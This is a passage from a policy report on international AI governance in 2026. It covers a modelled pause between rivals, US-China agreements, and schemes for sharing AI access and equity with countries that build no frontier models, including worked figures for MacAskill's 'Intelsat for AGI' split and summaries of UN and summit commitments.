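| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause cannot start |

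Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the number of months, which is not a forecast. Cheap inspection matters a great deal. A strong leader can shorten a pause, because a follower that expects only a small share of control gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The pause falls far short of Plan A's five years in every version.

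### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each published its own text of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely, except that the next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text refers to AI.

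The results of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are much less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

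| Subject | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Written texts from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written texts from both governments |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | November | Bessent's statement to CNBC |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | November | A report by BigGo Finance |

Trump and Xi also disagreed in public, with Trump rejecting global regulation of AI and Xi calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the main threats to better relations. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took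 place.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked a network in the other, officials could say so before anyone retaliated. But none of the known commitments limits development, allows inspections or provides for sharing models. A later agreement that did limit development would also affect countries outside the talks, because inspectors would have to count chips in places such as Abu Dhabi to rule out hidden training. Their governments could reasonably ask for access to models in return for letting the inspectors in.

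## Rules for sharing access with countries that build nothing

Most countries can't afford to help found a joint project and have no frontier programme that a rival would pay them to stop, so what they get depends mainly on what the builders agree to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow, giving them more control over their own technology, and winning their cooperation.

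A donor's motive affects the terms on which it shares access. A donor that wants a country to grow can train the country's engineers and leave, but one that wants the country's cooperation has reason to prefer hosted access or rented compute, which it can threaten to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use sharing to coerce recipient countries.

### What builders can share

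| What is shared | Capability | Delay | Price | Withdrawal | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access at a reduced price | Same public model as elsewhere | Usually none | Lower while the discount lasts | Supplier or its government, at any time | None |
| Compute | Depends on the models the country can get | Until someone publishes a suitable model | Covers chips, but not staff or local data | Donor can end rented time at once, but installed chips stay | Full control over what runs on installed chips |
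| Downloaded weights | Usually behind the best closed models | Until the developer publishes | No fee, but the country pays to run them | Nobody can recall a copy | None over the original |
| Money or equity | Any model on sale | None for public models | Helps with any bill | Donor can stop paying, but shares are harder to take back | None with cash, possibly votes with shares |
| Training | No model by itself | Years before it has much effect | Makes the other forms cheaper to use | Nobody can take skills back, though people may emigrate | No vote, but better-informed negotiators |

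The main obstacle to hosted access is often its price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Charging less there can be profitable, because a developer gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of serving them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched a plan with tighter limits in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. But people in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price, and a developer that is short of chips loses money whenever a discounted user takes the place of one who would pay in full.

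Small countries can afford compute more easily if they share it. The system of 640 H100 chips described earlier would cost about $32 million upfront and serve 100,000 officials. Fifteen small states with fewer than 7,000 officials each could run it together. They would have to agree on each member's share of the computing time, and on what happens if the country that houses the chips wants more than its share.

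A joint project could also pass its model to a licensed organisation in each participating state, which would adapt the model and sell access in that country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes this as an alternative to the project serving every country itself. This arrangement would give each country more influence over how the model works in its languages and public services. But a single licensee could overcharge, as national telephone companies did with Intelsat's satellite links, so each country would do better to have at least two.

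Money is the most flexible form of help because a country can spend it on what it needs most, which may be power lines rather than chatbots. But money is hard to raise. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. The promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, but a company that earned them would have a strong incentive to escape it. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

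Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, but only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. The fund would pay out the most when AI companies were doing well, which is probably also when AI would disrupt other countries' economies most.

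Training has lasting effects only if the trainees can find jobs. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Each form of help is also of little use without the others. Engineers need chips, chips need electricity, and users need an internet connection, which only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had in 2023.

Some of this sharing may be unnecessary, because companies already sell hosted access almost everywhere and anyone can download open-weight models. Dennis and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, and it has become stronger now that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. Public money would therefore do the most good in areas where companies see little profit, such as rural internet connections, data in neglected languages and backup capacity for hospitals.

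Sharing access can also spread dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on that spread. A programme could, for example, give a health ministry generous access to ordinary models but restrict the versions with the strongest cyber capabilities to vetted defenders. This restriction would exclude few of the uses that poor countries need most.

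### Four ways to divide the benefits

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone, including people who did nothing to develop advanced technology, has a moral claim to benefit materially from it, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. The paper contrasts two inventions. A family of London barber-surgeons kept the obstetric forceps secret for generations to protect its business, while mothers and babies died in births the instrument could have made safer. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt royalty-free, and the design spread quickly around the world.

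The philosophers give five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared store of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. The arguments support different ways of dividing the benefits.

The human-rights argument supports sharing access according to need. It is strongest where a technology is the best practical way to provide food, health care or education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument weakens as people's basic needs are met and eventually stops applying. They also doubt that most ordinary uses of AI are yet necessary for securing human rights. A rule based only on need would therefore give little to a middle-income country that had good clinics but no control over its AI supply.

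Nobody earns their nationality, which is a reason to divide access by population. AI models draw on a shared store of knowledge, which is a reason to divide access by contribution, but contribution is hard to measure. Counting money would leave countries that build nothing with no access, while counting the text that models learn from would give English-speaking countries far more access than their share of the world's population would.

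All five arguments concern people, so they give little support to giving every country an equal share. The case for equal shares is mainly practical. Governments sign treaties, and a small state needs a reason to join one. It also has costs that hardly depend on its size, such as setting up an office to test models and negotiate contracts.

MacAskill's plan for "Intelsat for AGI" combines two of these rules. It sets aside 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If N countries with a total population of P qualify, a country with population p owns

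5/N + 5 × p/P

per cent of the project. Suppose the project is worth $1 trillion and the pool goes to the 184 UN members outside the founding group, with about 7.4 billion people between them. The pool is then worth $100 billion. The table compares Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with about 1.46 billion.

| Rule | Tuvalu, total | Tuvalu, per person | India, total | India, per person |
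|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally by country | $543 million | $54,300 | $543 million | $0.37 |
| By population | $135,000 | $13.51 | $19.7 billion | $13.51 |
| MacAskill's half and half | $272 million | $27,200 | $10.1 billion | $6.94 |

Under MacAskill's rule, a person in Tuvalu would own about 3,900 times as much as a person in India. A country of average size, 40 million people, would get the same under all three rules. Smaller countries gain from the half split equally among countries, and larger ones lose.

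These figures are the value of the shares, so the yearly income would be much smaller. If the project paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, Tuvalu would receive $1,360 per person and India 35 cents. In the earlier example, hosted access to a strong model cost $66 per official per year. For a large country, a modest discount on access could therefore be worth much more than its share of the pool.

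Dividing the pool by need would do more for the poorest than either half of MacAskill's formula. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If the whole pool went to these roughly 800 million people, each would own shares worth about $120. But a richer country that agreed not to compete would get no reward.

The pool would give countries very little power. Under Forethought's version of the plan, only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the project's board. Tuvalu would own about 0.03 per cent and India almost exactly 1 per cent. Even China would fall just short unless it bought more shares. It is also unclear whether free shares count as investment. The project could let small countries combine their shares and elect a governor together, much as groups of countries share seats on the World Bank's board.

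### Whether the conditions keep countries dependent

A country has to give up frontier training outside the project to stay in good standing and keep its share of the pool. MacAskill sets this condition mainly for safety, because he wants countries outside the project to gain enough from it that they have less reason to steal its models, neglect safety or race. He also thinks sharing is fairer, but the condition makes it part of a bargain.

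*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the Nagoya Protocol as an example of a similar agreement, under which users of genetic resources share their gains with the countries that supply them. Bargains tend to favour countries with something to offer or withhold, and a promise by Togo not to train a frontier model is worth little. But even the poorest countries can help catch criminals who misuse AI, which is useful to rich countries because an attack can come from anywhere.

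The obvious objection to MacAskill's condition is that forbidding countries to build an alternative would keep them permanently dependent. At first, though, the training limit of 10^27 operations would forbid very little. It is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, the largest documented model trained across scattered sites, so a country could still train useful models for its own languages and hospitals.

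The project would probably have to lower the limit, however, as better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute kept halving every eight months, the limit would fall about 4,000-fold in eight years. A model like Covenant-72B would then be illegal without permission. The draft treaty does not list changes to the limit among its major decisions, so the United States could presumably change it alone.

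The rule that only members can buy frontier chips would create dependence much sooner. But the treaty sets no minimum investment, so a poor state might be able to join by investing a token amount and gain the right to buy chips. That would be a large improvement if the project accepted such members.

A country could also lose everything at once if members voted that it was no longer in good standing. The treaty is temporary, and a permanent agreement is due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the members may need little cooperation from anyone else, so countries outside the project would negotiate from a weaker position than they have now.

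For Tuvalu or Togo, agreeing not to build frontier AI in return for shares and a promised supply is still probably better than the present arrangement, in which they depend on foreign developers and have neither. India and Brazil have much more reason to object, because they might one day build a frontier model with partners. By agreeing not to, they would give up a threat that could win them better terms.

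MacAskill could answer much of the objection while keeping the limit on training. Countries outside the project could buy chips for running models if they let inspectors check how the chips were used. They could keep shares they had already received even if they later lost good standing, and an independent panel could hear appeals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests instead that countries get access to safe models by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A country could accept those terms without promising never to build a frontier model.

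### What the UN and recent summits have agreed

The UN bodies and summits that discussed AI in 2026 produced scientific advice, safety commitments and calls for investment, but none required a developer or a state to provide a frontier model.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. In July it warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel's November brief on routes to AI capacity deals more directly with countries that build nothing. But the panel advises governments and cannot order a company to serve anyone.

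The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 (United Nations, 2026). Its purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

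According to the session summary described in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, access to relevant technologies and resources is essential, but countries also need to build capacity. The summary records where the two co-chairs saw agreement and does not oblige anyone to supply anything. The next session is in New York in May 2027. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), two leaders of the safety discussions ask for a trust fund to help poorer countries attend. The fund would give those countries more say in the rules, but not access to a model.

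Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI, and at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi he set a target of $3 billion. In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), though more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a related UN network. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) described the fund as a proposal in late November, five weeks before Guterres was due to leave office.

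The fund's $3 billion target is less than a tenth of the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, so the fund could not build a frontier model, but it could do a lot for access. A system that runs the best open-weight model for 100,000 officials costs about $12 million a year, so $3 billion would pay for fifty of them for five years. Some of the money would have to go to electricity, internet connections and staff training, but the sum is large enough to make a real difference to small administrations.

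Earlier commitments were much smaller. In 2024, the United States launched a partnership with $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners had announced a similar amount for Africa in 2023. Loans can also help, but the American export bank approved only about $8 million for foreign purchases of AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

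The New Delhi summit ended with a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration endorsed initiatives including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary, so a company can support it and still refuse a customer.

In a stronger proposal that month, researchers advising the G7 asked its members to set "enforceable guarantees" of safe and lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*). Such guarantees would have directly addressed the risk of withdrawal. Discussions at the Evian summit in June instead covered exemptions for a few trusted partners and were inconclusive.

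In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories express a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but their commitments are about safety. Developers sensibly promise to maintain ways of shutting down their own models, but they do not promise to keep a service running or to warn customers before it stops. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of safety tests in a standard form and to create a shared public collection that could include testing tools. These measures would help a country judge the AI it buys.

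Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This is the most useful idea on access to come out of the summits, but Xinhua reports no funding figure, number of chips or date. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to allAfrica, it would cover testing, transparency and oversight, and would include help for countries to apply the rules.

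Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its subjects are to include human control of AI, independent checks, disclosure of incidents and beneficial use. Beneficial use could include access for poorer countries, which could ask for it during the negotiations. The compact does not yet bind anyone.

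### What companies offer governments

Governments can get access directly from developers without waiting for an international agreement. OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering to help governments build data centres at home and provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. It runs the programme in coordination with the US government. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, including a laboratory in Nairobi to support local AI businesses.

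Discounted offers from AI companies can arrive much faster than help from a UN fund, and they often include training or infrastructure as well as models. A country with little money may get a good deal from a company that wants future customers there. But the company will usually want the country's schools and ministries to build their work around its products, which makes it harder to stop using them when the discount ends.

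The company can end such an offer on the terms in its contract, and its government may be able to end it sooner, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Local data centres reduce this risk only if the buyer controls both the chips and the weights of a model it can run without the supplier.

The buyer may also want the power to end access. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Such a clause would help if a model in a Barbadian ministry malfunctioned, but it would not stop an AI agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from abroad, because Barbados would have no contract governing that agent.

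A country buying access could ask the company for six months' notice before a service ends, a copy of its data in a format other systems can read, and help moving to an open-weight model. The company can promise these things for its own decisions, but its government could still order an immediate suspension. A country that wants protection against that needs a separate commitment from Washington or Beijing.
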